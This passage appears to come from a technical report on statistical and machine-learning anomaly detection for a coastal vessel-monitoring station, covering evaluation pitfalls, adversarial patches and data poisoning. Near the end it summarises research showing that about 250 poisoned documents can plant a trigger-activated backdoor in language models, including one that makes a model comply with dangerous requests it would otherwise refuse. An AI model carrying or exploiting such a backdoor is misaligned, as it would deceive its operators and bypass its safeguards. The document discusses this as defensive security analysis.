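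As Le Lan and Dinh accept, engineers don't choose their measurements to defeat the detector. But they often inherit them from equipment designed for another purpose, and few developers justify the choice. Another proposed remedy, flagging tracks that are suspiciously likely as well as those that are unlikely, also depends on how the data are described. The conformal limit on false alarms holds under any of these descriptions because it uses only the ranking of scores. The detector flags 1% of ordinary vessels whether it works in knots or in minutes, but it flags different vessels in each case.

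Le Lan and Dinh recommend dividing the density of ordinary tracks by a second density, an explicit guess about what anomalies look like. This ratio stays the same however the tracks are described. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reach a similar conclusion from Bayes' rule. The odds that a track is hostile depend on how common such tracks are among threats, divided by how common they are among ordinary vessels. The station's records supply only the denominator.

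Li and colleagues also give an example in which a worse model makes a better detector. Suppose that ordinary vessels' speeds follow a bell curve around an average of 0, measured in standard deviations, and that threats follow the same curve around 2. A perfect model of ordinary traffic rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, and it ranks a random threat as more unusual than a random ordinary vessel 86% of the time. A badly wrong model that rates every higher speed as more unusual does so 92% of the time, but only because the threats happen to be fast. If they were slow by the same amount, its figure would fall to 8%, while the perfect model's would stay at 86%. Li and colleagues found the same effect in image data, where deliberately degrading a density model steadily improved its detection of foreign images.

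### Using the ship classifier as a detector

The engineers might hope that the station's supervised classifier could also help them detect unfamiliar vessels, such as a sailing yacht, which belongs to none of its five classes. They could flag a photograph if the highest class probability is low, or if the photograph's *features*, the network's internal measurements of it, lie far from those of the training photographs.

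Li and colleagues devote most of their paper to criticising these two methods. A low probability means that the classifier can't distinguish between its classes, not that the ship falls outside all of them. A tanker in haze can get a low probability even though the network was trained on tankers, while a yacht, which belongs to none of its classes, may get a high probability of being a fishing boat. Across 14 image classifiers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, methods based on the classifier's output also accepted more than 60% of images from outside its classes.

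Anomaly detectors that rely on learned features fail for a related reason. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. Feature distance ranked dogs as more foreign than images of the trained classes only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned features that separate them.

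Larger models trained on more data do better, but the improvement is slow. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the largest model's features for both familiar and foreign images. No real detector has the advantage of training on the foreign images it will face, yet the classifier still ranked more than 5% of pairs wrongly on a difficult comparison. They also tried adding a class for "anything else". They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It later recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice. For the station, such a class would help against threats that resemble the examples the engineers included.

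### When foreign inputs can be learned

Detectors often work, so theorists have asked what has to be true for them to succeed. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call the task *learnable* if a single method, given enough normal data, can get as close as desired to the best achievable result for every combination of normal and foreign data that the engineers consider possible.

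If they consider every combination possible, the task is not learnable, because identical training data can come from two situations that need different rules, as with the thermal camera. For example, hostile vessels might loop offshore, as a few ordinary ones do, or they might dash for the beach.

Fang and colleagues proved that, even if normal and foreign data never overlap, ordinary neural networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They obtained better results under narrower assumptions. If there are only finitely many possible distributions of normal data, the task is learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single rule comes close to the best possible result both on the normal data and on every kind of foreign data that might accompany it. Foreign images that differ clearly from the normal ones in both subject and style can meet such conditions.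 They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, replied that theory had been too pessimistic. The usual definition of learnability requires engineers to be able to say in advance how much data will be enough. They also considered a weaker definition, under which the method must eventually succeed but nobody has to know beforehand how much data that will take. Several negative results became positive under the weaker definition, although assuming no overlap was still not enough by itself.

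| Assumption about normal and foreign data | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| They don't overlap | No |
| A known minimum gap separates them | Yes, and engineers can say in advance how much data they need if the normal data lie in a region of limited size |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one or the other varies smoothly | Yes, on the same terms |
| They don't overlap, and the normal data fill a region without bends or hollows | No, if there are two or more measurements |
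| As in the previous row, and the normal data have a density | Yes, but engineers can't say in advance how much data they need |

Suppose there were a guaranteed minimum gap, in speed and position together, between any threat's track and any track an ordinary vessel might make. The station could then accept every track that is closer than that gap to a recorded ordinary one and flag the rest. This nearest-neighbour detector would never miss a threat, and its false alarms would become rarer as the records grew. But the proof that it catches every threat depends on the minimum gap, which is an assumption about how smugglers behave, and no number of ordinary tracks can confirm it.

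### A hundred false alarms a day

Even a detector that catches most threats can be hard to use if threats are rare. Suppose that it screens 10,000 vessel tracks a day, one of which is hostile, with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. On average, it will flag about 100 ordinary tracks each day, and it will flag the hostile one on nine days in ten, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real. Even with a perfect detection rate, only about one alarm in 101 would be real.

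In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson made this argument about systems that look for intruders in computer networks. He concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the rate they need may sometimes be unattainable. Test data can hide this problem. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) found that anomalies made up more than half of the test data in some public data sets. At that base rate, about 99% of the station's alarms would be real.

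At the station's base rate, the false alarm rate must fall to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be real. With n calibration tracks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so reaching this rate requires over 11,000 tracks.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Fewest calibration tracks | Tracks for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% | 99 | 300 |
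| 0.1% | 10 | 8% | 999 | 3,000 |
| 0.009% | 0.9 | 50% | 11,100 | 33,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% | 100,000 | 300,000 |

The last column applies the rule of three to a station that raises an alarm only when a track scores higher than every calibration track. The third column is optimistic because it assumes the detector catches 90% of threats at every threshold. In practice, a stricter threshold misses more threats, and the calibration tracks don't show how many more.

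Eleven thousand tracks is little more than a day's traffic, so the station can easily collect them, but making sure they are all innocent is harder. If one track in 10,000 is hostile, there is about a two in three chance that the set contains at least one hostile track. If a smuggler's track has the highest score, only a vessel that behaves even more strangely will trigger an alarm. The engineers should therefore have somebody investigate the few highest-scoring tracks before they fix the threshold.

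The station could also limit the share of false alarms directly. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* uses all of a day's p-values to set a threshold so that, on average, false alarms make up no more than a chosen share of all alarms. Bates and colleagues proved that this guarantee holds for conformal p-values even though they share a calibration set. With a limit of 50% and 10,000 tracks, a lone hostile vessel needs a p-value of at most 0.5/10,000 to raise an alarm, which requires about 20,000 calibration tracks. On a day without threats, every alarm is false, so the limit only ensures that the station raises an alarm on at most half of such days.

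Whether a hundred false alarms a day is too many depends on what the operator does after each alarm. An alarm raises the chance that a vessel is hostile from 0.01% to 0.9%, roughly a ninetyfold increase. A 0.9% chance may justify spending a minute looking at the vessel's track on a screen, but it wouldn't justify sending a patrol boat.

### What a detection claim costs

These calculations assumed a 90% detection rate. To support that rate with evidence, the engineers need to test the detector on threats. If it flags all of 29 independent, representative threats, they can claim a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, because a detector with a true rate of 90% would catch all 29 only 4.7% of the time (0.9^29). If it misses one, they need 46 threats in total to make the same claim. To claim at least 99% with the same confidence, they need 299 threats and no misses.

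These are small numbers compared with the 3,000 test photographs, but at this base rate the station would have to search about 290,000 vessels at random to find 29 smugglers. If the station has caught three in ten years and the detector flags all three tracks, the engineers can claim only that the detection rate is at least 37%. Even that claim assumes the three are typical, which they won't be if the police mostly stop fast boats at night.

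The usual alternative is to stage the threats. The station could pay crews to play the smuggler, or insert artificial tracks into the records. This provides 29 threats in a few weeks, but they represent only what the planners imagined. Suppose that half of real smugglers sprint for the beach and the detector catches all of them, while the other half drift in with the fishing fleet and it catches one in five, so that its true detection rate is 60%. If the exercise consists entirely of sprints, the detector will flag all 29, and the calculation will support a claim of 90% that is false for the smugglers the station faces. The tracks also have to be independent, and 29 runs by one crew along one route are not.

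The engineers can make a narrower claim that is easier to defend. They can list the types of behaviour they want to catch, stage each one separately with different crews, routes and weather, and report a detection rate for each. With five types, 44 tracks of each and no misses, they can claim with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 90% for all five types at once. The 90% minimum then also applies to any mixture of the five, so they don't need to know which type smugglers prefer. They must still show that the staged tracks resemble real examples of each type, and the claim doesn't cover any other type.

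A detector's failures in a staged test are easier to interpret than its successes. If a hired crew sails a plausible smuggling run and the detector doesn't flag it, the engineers have found a way past the detector, even if the crew isn't representative of real smugglers.

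## How do the two compare when tested on the same threats?

If the station had plenty of labelled smuggling tracks, its engineers could train a supervised classifier on them and compare it with the anomaly detector on the same staged runs. Researchers have made this kind of comparison mostly on computer networks, where they can stage thousands of attacks cheaply and record exactly when each happened.

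### Attacks the methods had seen and attacks they hadn't

*Learning intrusion detection* (Laskov, Düssel and colleagues, 2005) compared seven supervised and four unsupervised methods on the KDD Cup 1999 data, which describe network connections from two staged exercises. About 80% of the original records are attacks, mostly of a few noisy kinds, so the researchers drew balanced samples of 2,000 connections in which 5% were attacks. In one test, the attacks were of 22 types that also appeared in the training data. In the other, they came from the later exercise and included 17 new types.

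On known types of attack, the best supervised method, a decision tree, detected 95% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%. All the supervised methods did significantly worse when the test included new types. The unsupervised methods did about equally well in both tests, roughly matching the supervised methods' results on the test with new types. Laskov and colleagues concluded that unsupervised methods are the clear favourite in practice wherever unknown attacks can be expected. But the two kinds of method performed about the same on unknown attacks, so the reason to prefer unsupervised methods is that they save the work of labelling.

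Even that saving is smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose the settings of each unsupervised method, such as the number of clusters, by its score on ten labelled validation sets. An operator with no labels couldn't do this and would probably get worse results. The 17 types also weren't all new in the ordinary sense. One of them, SAINT, is a network scanner derived from SATAN, which was among the 22.

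Twenty years later, *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (Liu and a co-author, 2025) repeated the comparison on CICIDS2017, a more recent set of staged attacks. Two supervised neural networks were almost perfect on familiar attacks, but their detection rates dropped drastically on new ones. The *local outlier factor*, an unsupervised method, compares how isolated a data point is with how isolated its neighbours are. It detected a large share of the new attacks but raised more false alarms.

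This confirms that supervised methods lose much of their advantage on new attacks. It is weaker evidence that unsupervised methods are better on these attacks, because any detector can catch more attacks by flagging more traffic. A fair comparison holds the false alarm rate fixed, as Laskov and colleagues did when they found that the two performed equally well.

Oliva and colleagues tested supervised learning on vessel tracks, and Hage and colleagues tested unsupervised learning, but they used different data, so their results can't show which approach works better.

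### Thirty methods on 57 data sets

In the broadest comparison, *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested 14 unsupervised, 7 semi-supervised and 9 supervised methods on 57 data sets from medicine, finance, image recognition and other fields. They trained each method on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. No unsupervised method was better than the others by a statistically significant margin, and some neural networks did worse than much simpler methods.

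With only 1% of the anomalies labelled, most semi-supervised methods, which treat all the remaining data as unlabelled, beat the best unsupervised method. Most supervised methods needed 10% to do so. At 1%, the median area under the ROC curve was 0.76 for semi-supervised methods and 0.61 for supervised ones (guessing gives 0.5). At 5%, the medians were 0.81 and 0.73.

If 300 smugglers had passed the station in ten years, the three it caught would be 1% of them. But ADBench draws its labelled and test anomalies from the same pool, whereas the station's three are probably not typical, so a model may learn little from them about the other 297. ADBench also keeps the proportion of anomalies the same in training and test, and doesn't deliberately hold back whole kinds of anomaly from training, so its main results concern known threats.

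In a second experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the real anomalies with four types of artificial ones. The examples in this table show what each type could look like at the station.

| Type of anomaly | Example | Which methods did best |
|---|---|---|
| Local: slightly unlike similar items | A fishing boat somewhat faster than other fishing boats | Unsupervised (local outlier factor) |
| Global: far from everything | A vessel with an extreme speed in a place where none sail | Unsupervised (nearest neighbour) |
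| Dependency: ordinary values in an odd combination | A high speed and a sharp turn, each common but never found together | Unsupervised (nearest neighbour) |
| Clustered: many similar anomalies | A gang whose boats all make the same strange run | Methods with labels |

On local anomalies, nearly every method trained with labels did worse than the unsupervised local outlier factor, however many labels were used. Han and colleagues suggest that the labelled examples were too varied to represent the whole type and may have biased the training. This result favours unsupervised learning, but the experiment overstates the advantage. The researchers generated the anomalies from the same kinds of definition that the detectors use, and they could see afterwards which detector had done best. An engineer has to choose a detector beforehand, and it will work well only if smugglers are unusual in the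 way the engineer expected.

Unsupervised methods are particularly weak against repeated threats. When Han and colleagues copied each anomaly until there were six times as many, the unsupervised methods' scores fell by a median of 16%, while the other methods' scores hardly changed. Supervised methods depend on their labels, but mislabelling 5% of the data reduced their median score by only about 2%.

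### Tests that are too easy or wrongly marked

The value of these comparisons depends on the quality of their data, and some popular data sets are poor. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh call a detection problem trivial if a single line of standard code can solve it. A typical line flags any measurement that jumps by more than a fixed amount from the previous one. Such lines solved 316 of the 367 records in Yahoo's benchmark, then the most cited. In about half of NASA's spacecraft records, the anomaly changed the signal by several orders of magnitude.

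Wu and Keogh used the correct answers to find a threshold for each record, so their line of code isn't a working detector. But it does show that a high score on those records is weak evidence of a complicated neural network's ability.

Labels in these benchmarks are often wrong too. One record in a benchmark from the company Numenta tracks taxi demand in New York and has five labelled anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that equally deserved a label, such as Independence Day and a large street protest. A detector that flagged only those seven would score zero. In other records, the anomaly tends to come near the end because the machine then broke down. A program that always flags the last reading therefore has an excellent chance of being right.

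They urged researchers to abandon the old benchmarks and offered a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive. Each of its 250 records contains exactly one anomaly. Wherever possible, they confirmed the anomaly from a separate source, for instance by checking an odd pulse reading against a heart trace from the same moment. But *PaAno* (2026), which presents a new detector, criticises common benchmarks for assuming that anomalies occur only once. It uses TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark that corrects inconsistent labels and makes more realistic assumptions about when anomalies occur.

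Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found errors in CICIDS2017, the data set in the 2025 comparison. Its creators had made mistakes in generating the traffic, grouping packets into connections, calculating features and attaching labels. Correcting these mistakes changed more than 20% of the records, so a model with near-perfect accuracy on the uncorrected version must have learned some of the mistakes as well as the attacks.

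### A scoring rule that rewards guessing

Researchers who work with time series often report the *F1 score*, which combines the detection rate R with the *precision* P, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a pump's sensor takes 1,000 readings and the pump is faulty during 100 consecutive ones. A program ignores the sensor and flags each reading at random with a probability of 3%. On average, it flags 3 of the faulty readings and 27 of the 900 normal ones. Its precision is 10%, its detection rate is 3%, and its F1 score is 0.05.

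Under a rule called *point adjustment*, a detector that flags any reading within an anomaly gets credit for the whole anomaly. The reasoning is that one alert may be enough to send an engineer to the pump. The random program has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of the 100 faulty readings. When it does, all 100 count as detected, so its detection rate rises to 100%, its precision to 100/127, or 79%, and its F1 score to 0.88. An engineer who followed its alerts would still inspect a healthy pump nine times out of ten.

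Real detectors also gain from point adjustment, which raises the F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85 in an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022). Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, showed that random scores can easily match the best published methods under this rule. They also found that an untrained model did about as well as existing methods even without the rule. This second result is more worrying because it casts doubt on the detectors as well as their scoring.

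Kim and colleagues proposed giving credit for the whole anomaly only if the detector flags at least a set percentage of it. With a 20% minimum, the random program, which flags about 3%, would almost never qualify. Others have proposed further scores, and Lyu (2026) tested whether random programs can still do well on them in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, a single-author preprint. Lyu counted a random program as successful on a record if it scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors. This table gives the share of UCR records on which it succeeded, by the number of attempts from which the best was reported.

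| Score | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-wise area under the ROC curve | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Point-wise area under the precision–recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Affiliation F1, which gives credit for flags near an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |

When each record contains one rare anomaly, a random program's ROC area varies widely around 0.5, so the best of many attempts can look impressive. The program's precision stays close to the anomaly's share of the record, typically 0.34%, so repeated attempts barely improve it. A buyer should ask how many runs a supplier made before choosing the result it advertises. ADBench avoids this problem by averaging three runs.

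Researchers are still fixing flaws in the newer scores. One family of scores gives credit for detections within a margin of time around each anomaly. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that widening this margin raises the score a detector can get by chance, and proposes correcting for the score a random detector would get. According to *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, it remains unclear which methods perform best, largely because evaluation has been flawed.

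### Thirty security papers

Research on supervised learning has no better record on this. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers read each paper and discussed it in front of a third, who could settle disputes.

| Mistake | Papers at least partly affected |
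|---|---|
| Data that don't represent the real problem | 90% |
| Training with information that wouldn't be available in use | 73% |
| Testing only in the laboratory | More than 50% |
| Unsuitable performance measures | More than 50% |
| Neglect of attackers who target the model itself | More than 50% |
| Inaccurate labels | At least 17% |
| Shortcuts in the data | At least 17% |
| Settings tuned on the test set | At least 17% |
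| No adequate comparison with simpler methods | At least 17% |
| Ignoring the base rate | At least 17% |

Every paper contained at least three of these mistakes, and only 22% of the instances were discussed in the text. The reviewers chose the 30 papers as prominent uses of machine learning rather than at random, but if anything that makes the result worse. Of the 135 authors they contacted, 49 replied, and all 49 accepted that their own paper might contain at least one of the mistakes.

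Arp and colleagues also measured the effect of such mistakes. In one experiment, they trained a supervised detector of malicious Android apps, taking the harmless apps from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores. It detected 96% of the malicious apps, but one of its five most useful signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store. When both kinds of app came from Google's store, it detected 85%. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so someone looking at accuracy alone would have missed most of the drop in detection.

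An unsupervised system did no better when researchers re-examined it. Kitsune, a network detector built from autoencoders like the station's, calculates 115 features for every packet. Its developers had tested it on two hours of traffic during which the Mirai botnet, a program that takes over household devices, spread through a small network. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counts packets and raises an alarm when the number in ten seconds leaves its normal range. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the rule detected 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune detected 88.2%. The rule would probably fail against an attack that produced less traffic, and Kitsune might then do better, but nobody can test that with this data set.

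### Should anyone look for the unknown?

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why so few network operators used anomaly detection when researchers had published so much about it. They argued that machine learning is much better at finding things similar to what it has already seen than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of ordinary traffic. Its users have to assume that whatever differs from those examples is hostile, which would be true only in the title's "closed world", where the examples cover everything harmless.

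Real networks violate that assumption daily, because harmless traffic is extremely varied and people keep installing new software. Errors are also more serious than in other uses of machine learning. An online shop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book, but an analyst may spend an hour on a false alarm. An alarm from an anomaly detector means only that something is unusual, so the analyst still has to work out whether it is dangerous. The station's operator has the same difficulty with a high reconstruction error. Sommer and Paxson wanted researchers to continue with anomaly detection, but to choose a narrow target and understand why it should stand out from normal activity.

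Laskov and colleagues found that labels gave little advantage on unknown attacks, which partly supports the objection that supervised learning has nothing to offer against an attack unlike any in its training data. ADBench also gives evidence against always preferring labels, because an unsupervised method suited to the type of anomaly often beat methods that had them. But its success depended on knowing the type, which is very close to the narrow target Sommer and Paxson asked for. Their argument is therefore strong against a detector sold as able to find anything hostile, but much weaker against one that looks for, say, ships whose reported speed doesn't match their movement.

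### Known threats, variants and new threats

For known threats with plenty of labelled examples, the evidence clearly favours supervised learning. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023), in *Which Algorithm can Detect Unknown Attacks?*, take it as established that trained detectors can find such attacks with very few false alarms. The flaws in the data make the exact scores doubtful, but supervised learning does better in both the old and new network comparisons. Where labels are scarce, ADBench favours semi-supervised methods if the labelled examples are typical. A station with a few dozen confirmed smugglers should therefore use those labels instead of relying on its autoencoder alone.

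Variants of known threats are harder to judge because few tests separate them from new ones. Laskov and colleagues group SAINT with attacks that have no close relative in the training data, and they don't report results for each type of attack. ADBench's results on clustered anomalies suggest that a few labels help a great deal when the threats resemble each other. If a smuggler changes his departure time, a supervised model could well catch him if it has learned to recognise the meeting with another ship offshore, but it will miss him if it has learned the departure time instead. Engineers can check which it has learned by training the model without any night runs and then testing it on them.

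There is no strong evidence that either kind of learning detects new threats. The case for unsupervised methods is stronger, because they don't depend on examples of the threat and either did about as well as supervised ones or detected more but raised more false alarms. That is a reason to run an unsupervised model alongside a supervised one, but not to assume that it will catch whatever the supervised one misses.

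All these tests also used "new" threats that the testers already knew. Someone had to recognise, record and label each attack before the testers could leave it out of the training data. If a detector had recognised all 17 new types in the KDD data, and future types of attack were random draws from the same source, the engineers could claim with 95% confidence that it would recognise at least 84% of future types (0.84^17 is about 5%). But the 17 types, like the station's staged smuggling runs, cover only what the organisers thought of.

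## Do the guarantees survive a deliberate attacker?

The 1.4% limit on the ship classifier's error rate assumes that the photographs it receives are selected at random, but an attacker can choose what it sees. If one paint scheme makes the classifier mistake a patrol boat for a ferry, an attacker who paints his boat that way will fool it every time, even while its error rate over all traffic stays at 1%. By the rule of three, if he has a copy of the classifier and tries 300 paint schemes, each with an independent 1% chance of success, he has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works.

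An attacker with a copy of the model can also do better than guess. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the cost function on a fixed set of photographs. The attacker can instead leave the parameters alone and change a photograph to raise the cost. An input altered to cause an error is called an *adversarial example*.

The detector's false alarm limit holds up better because it applies to ordinary vessels, whose scores don't change when an attacker alters only his own track. But an attacker cares about the share of threats the station misses, and the station never had a limit on that.

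Much of the work on certifying machine learning leaves attackers out. Delseny and colleagues exclude cybersecurity. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviews 217 papers, including many on robustness, but sets security threats aside on the grounds that they affect all systems. Some threats do, such as stolen passwords, but only a trained model can be attacked through its own loss function.

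### Patches and disguises

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied a shore camera much like the station's, which has to recognise uncrewed attack boats before they reach a port. Reifschneider trained three image detectors that found 91–96% of undisguised attack boats, then added computed patterns to the hulls in the photographs and counted how often a detector missed a boat it had found before.

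| What the attacker had | Boats hidden |
|---|---|
| The exact model | 18–23% |
| A model of the same family but a different size | 18–29% |
| Only a model of a different design | 5–8% |

Each rate comes from only 33 to 37 photographs, so the difference between the first two rows means little. Severe glare or spray raised the rates by up to 22 percentage points.

None of 420 attempts with patches made a detector relabel an attack boat as a harmless one. The rule of three can't be used here to put an upper limit of 0.7% on the success rate of future attacks, because the attempts reused a few dozen photographs and one way of making patches, and the next attacker may use a different method. Reifschneider accepts that relabelling may be possible, and cites an experiment on cars in which a patch made a detector report a bus in over 90% of trials.

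The hull patterns existed only on a computer. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) also included no physical tests, and its attacks had relatively low success against ships too, partly because a patch covers little of a large ship. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tested patches printed on paper, placing them on or around land vehicles and filming them from heights of about 40 and 60 metres in sun and shade. The boat results need a similar physical test.

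A boat hidden from the camera still shows up on radar, so the station can raise an alarm when a radar track has no matching camera detection. An attacker can get round this check by disguising the boat, which requires no knowledge of the model. Attackers in the Red Sea have used fishing boats, and some of their craft carried dummies that could pass for a crew. The camera detects such a boat and the classifier correctly labels it a fishing boat, so no test that compares the classifier's output with the correct labels can count this as an error.

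### Moving like ordinary traffic

The station can still look at how the boat moves. Reifschneider tested two rules, a limit on a vessel's speed and a limit on how fast it closes on the port. The limits came from ordinary traffic alone and mostly depended on the type of vessel the camera reported. Because no public recordings of real attacks exist, the study took harmless approaches from a week of US AIS data and replaced the last part of each with a simulated run at the port.

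The closing-rate rule flagged 94–95% of direct runs made at 15 to 20 knots by boats posing as pleasure craft. The speed rule flagged about 12% of these runs, because its limit for pleasure craft was 21.9 knots, above these speeds. Two kinds of more elaborate statistical model flagged 12% or less, and the best isolation forest flagged about 80%.

An attacker who knows the rules can try to evade them by approaching slowly and at an angle. Together, the two rules flagged 27% of such runs, mostly while the data being checked still included part of the harmless recorded approach. But a boat that stays under the closing-rate limit needs at least 31 minutes to arrive from six nautical miles out, so the rules guarantee the defender some time even when they detect nothing. This guarantee weakens if the boat approaches slowly and then turns towards the port at the last moment. When boats did this one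 nautical mile out, the rules flagged 92% of them, but with a median warning of half a minute. The rules also flagged 12.3% of harmless pleasure craft.

### Corrupting the training data

An attacker can also tamper with the training data, which is called *data poisoning*. Suppose somebody takes 40 photographs of patrol boats with a particular mark on the hull, labels them "fishing boat" and slips them into the classifier's 20,000 training photographs. The classifier may learn to answer "fishing boat" whenever the mark appears. This is a *backdoor*, and the held-out test won't reveal it unless the test photographs show the mark.

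If the engineers recheck the labels on about 1,450 photographs chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 40. Finding one may not alarm them, because at the average error rate that Northcutt and colleagues found, 20,000 labels contain over 600 honest mistakes. To be sure of removing all 40, they have to recheck every label, which is a lot of work but possible. An attacker can also alter the photographs and leave the labels correct, in which case checking labels doesn't help.

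The anomaly detector has no labels to check, and its data come from the vessels it is supposed to watch. At the station's 1% alarm threshold, a gang that gets ten very odd tracks into the set of 999 calibration tracks prevents an alarm for any track less odd than those ten. The gang can do this without falsifying anything, by sending empty boats along strange routes. An inspector who boards one will find no contraband and confirm the track as ordinary.

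If the station discards flagged tracks before it retrains, the gang can still shift the limit gradually. Its boats stay just inside the limit, the next model treats their routes as normal, and the limit moves outwards. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated this in an early experiment on a detector that learned the main patterns of traffic in a large computer network and flagged whatever didn't fit them. Adding moderate amounts of junk traffic to the training data greatly improved an attacker's chance of going unnoticed later, and increasing the junk gradually over several weeks made the poisoning itself harder to spot. A version of the detector that used statistics less sensitive to extreme values resisted the poisoning much better.

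A station that retrains its model to keep up with ordinary changes in traffic will also adapt to changes an attacker makes deliberately. The engineers could prevent this by no longer retraining, but then the yachts that arrive in June would set off alarms. They can at least keep an old set of trusted tracks and investigate when a new model scores them very differently.

Poisoning can work even if the attacker controls only a tiny share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models, which learn from unlabelled text, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. One hundred documents weren't enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish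 after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger, and the largest model was small by current standards. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. In a separate test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. But Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor during *fine-tuning*, the later stage that adapts a trained model, which made the model comply with dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse. Its success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. Han and colleagues found that randomly mislabelling 5% of the data hardly hurt supervised anomaly detectors, but an assessor can't infer from such results that a small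 share of deliberately bad data is harmless too.

### Proving a property for every input

A mathematical proof can hold against an attacker because it covers every input in a stated region, including the worst one the attacker could choose. Such a proof is possible because a trained network is a fixed function.

Suppose a very small network takes a vessel's implied speed i and reported speed r and measures the difference between them. One neuron outputs max(0, i − r), another outputs max(0, r − i), and the score is their sum. Such neurons are called *ReLUs*, and many networks consist largely of them. The engineers want to prove that the score stays below 3.5 whenever i is between 12 and 14 knots and r is between 11 and 13.

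1. They work out the range of each neuron. i − r lies between −1 and 3, so the first neuron outputs at most 3, and the second outputs at most 1. The score is therefore at most 4, which isn't good enough.
2. They split the problem in two. If i is at least r, the second neuron outputs 0 and the score is at most 3. If i is less than r, the first outputs 0 and the score is at most 1.

The score therefore never exceeds 3 for infinitely many pairs of speeds, and this can be shown without testing any of them. With 300 neurons there can be up to 2^300 cases, so the hard part is avoiding most of the splits.

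Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this in *Reluplex* for ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Its 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, take five measurements, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and choose one of five pieces of advice. The researchers wrote down ten properties, including that the network never advises that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checking a property on one network took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

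These checks are now part of an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 combinations of property and network within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 and found *counterexamples*, specific inputs that break the property, for the other 47. The winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It also proved all 18 statements about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each statement covered small changes to the pixels of one picture.

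It is harder to prove that a network withstands larger changes. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and provably would still classify correctly after any change up to a stated size. One competition problem used networks trained to make such proofs easier. On small colour pictures in ten classes, one network got 83.5% right, but its certified accuracy was 66.0% when every pixel value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. Another got 57.2% right, and its certified accuracy was 35.5% for changes of up to 8 steps. Networks trained in the ordinary way get well over 90% of these pictures right, so training a network to make the proofs easier lowers its accuracy.

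Certified accuracy also lets the station extend its statistical limit to photographs that an attacker has slightly altered. Suppose the classifier labels 2,400 of the 3,000 test photographs correctly, with a proof for each that no small change would alter the label. The engineers can then claim with 95% confidence that it will classify at least 78% of new photographs correctly, whatever small change an attacker makes to them. The photographs themselves must still be drawn at random.

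The programs that produce the proofs also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 competitors gave at least one wrong verdict or invalid counterexample, including the winner, which had one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they notice a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. On one set of 200 problems, a program called ACT reported proving every statement, while the runner-up proved 123. No other program found a counterexample, so ACT got full marks, though it gave ten wrong verdicts on other problems. Another weakness is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues want competitors to eventually supply proofs that others can check.

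### Certificates from random noise

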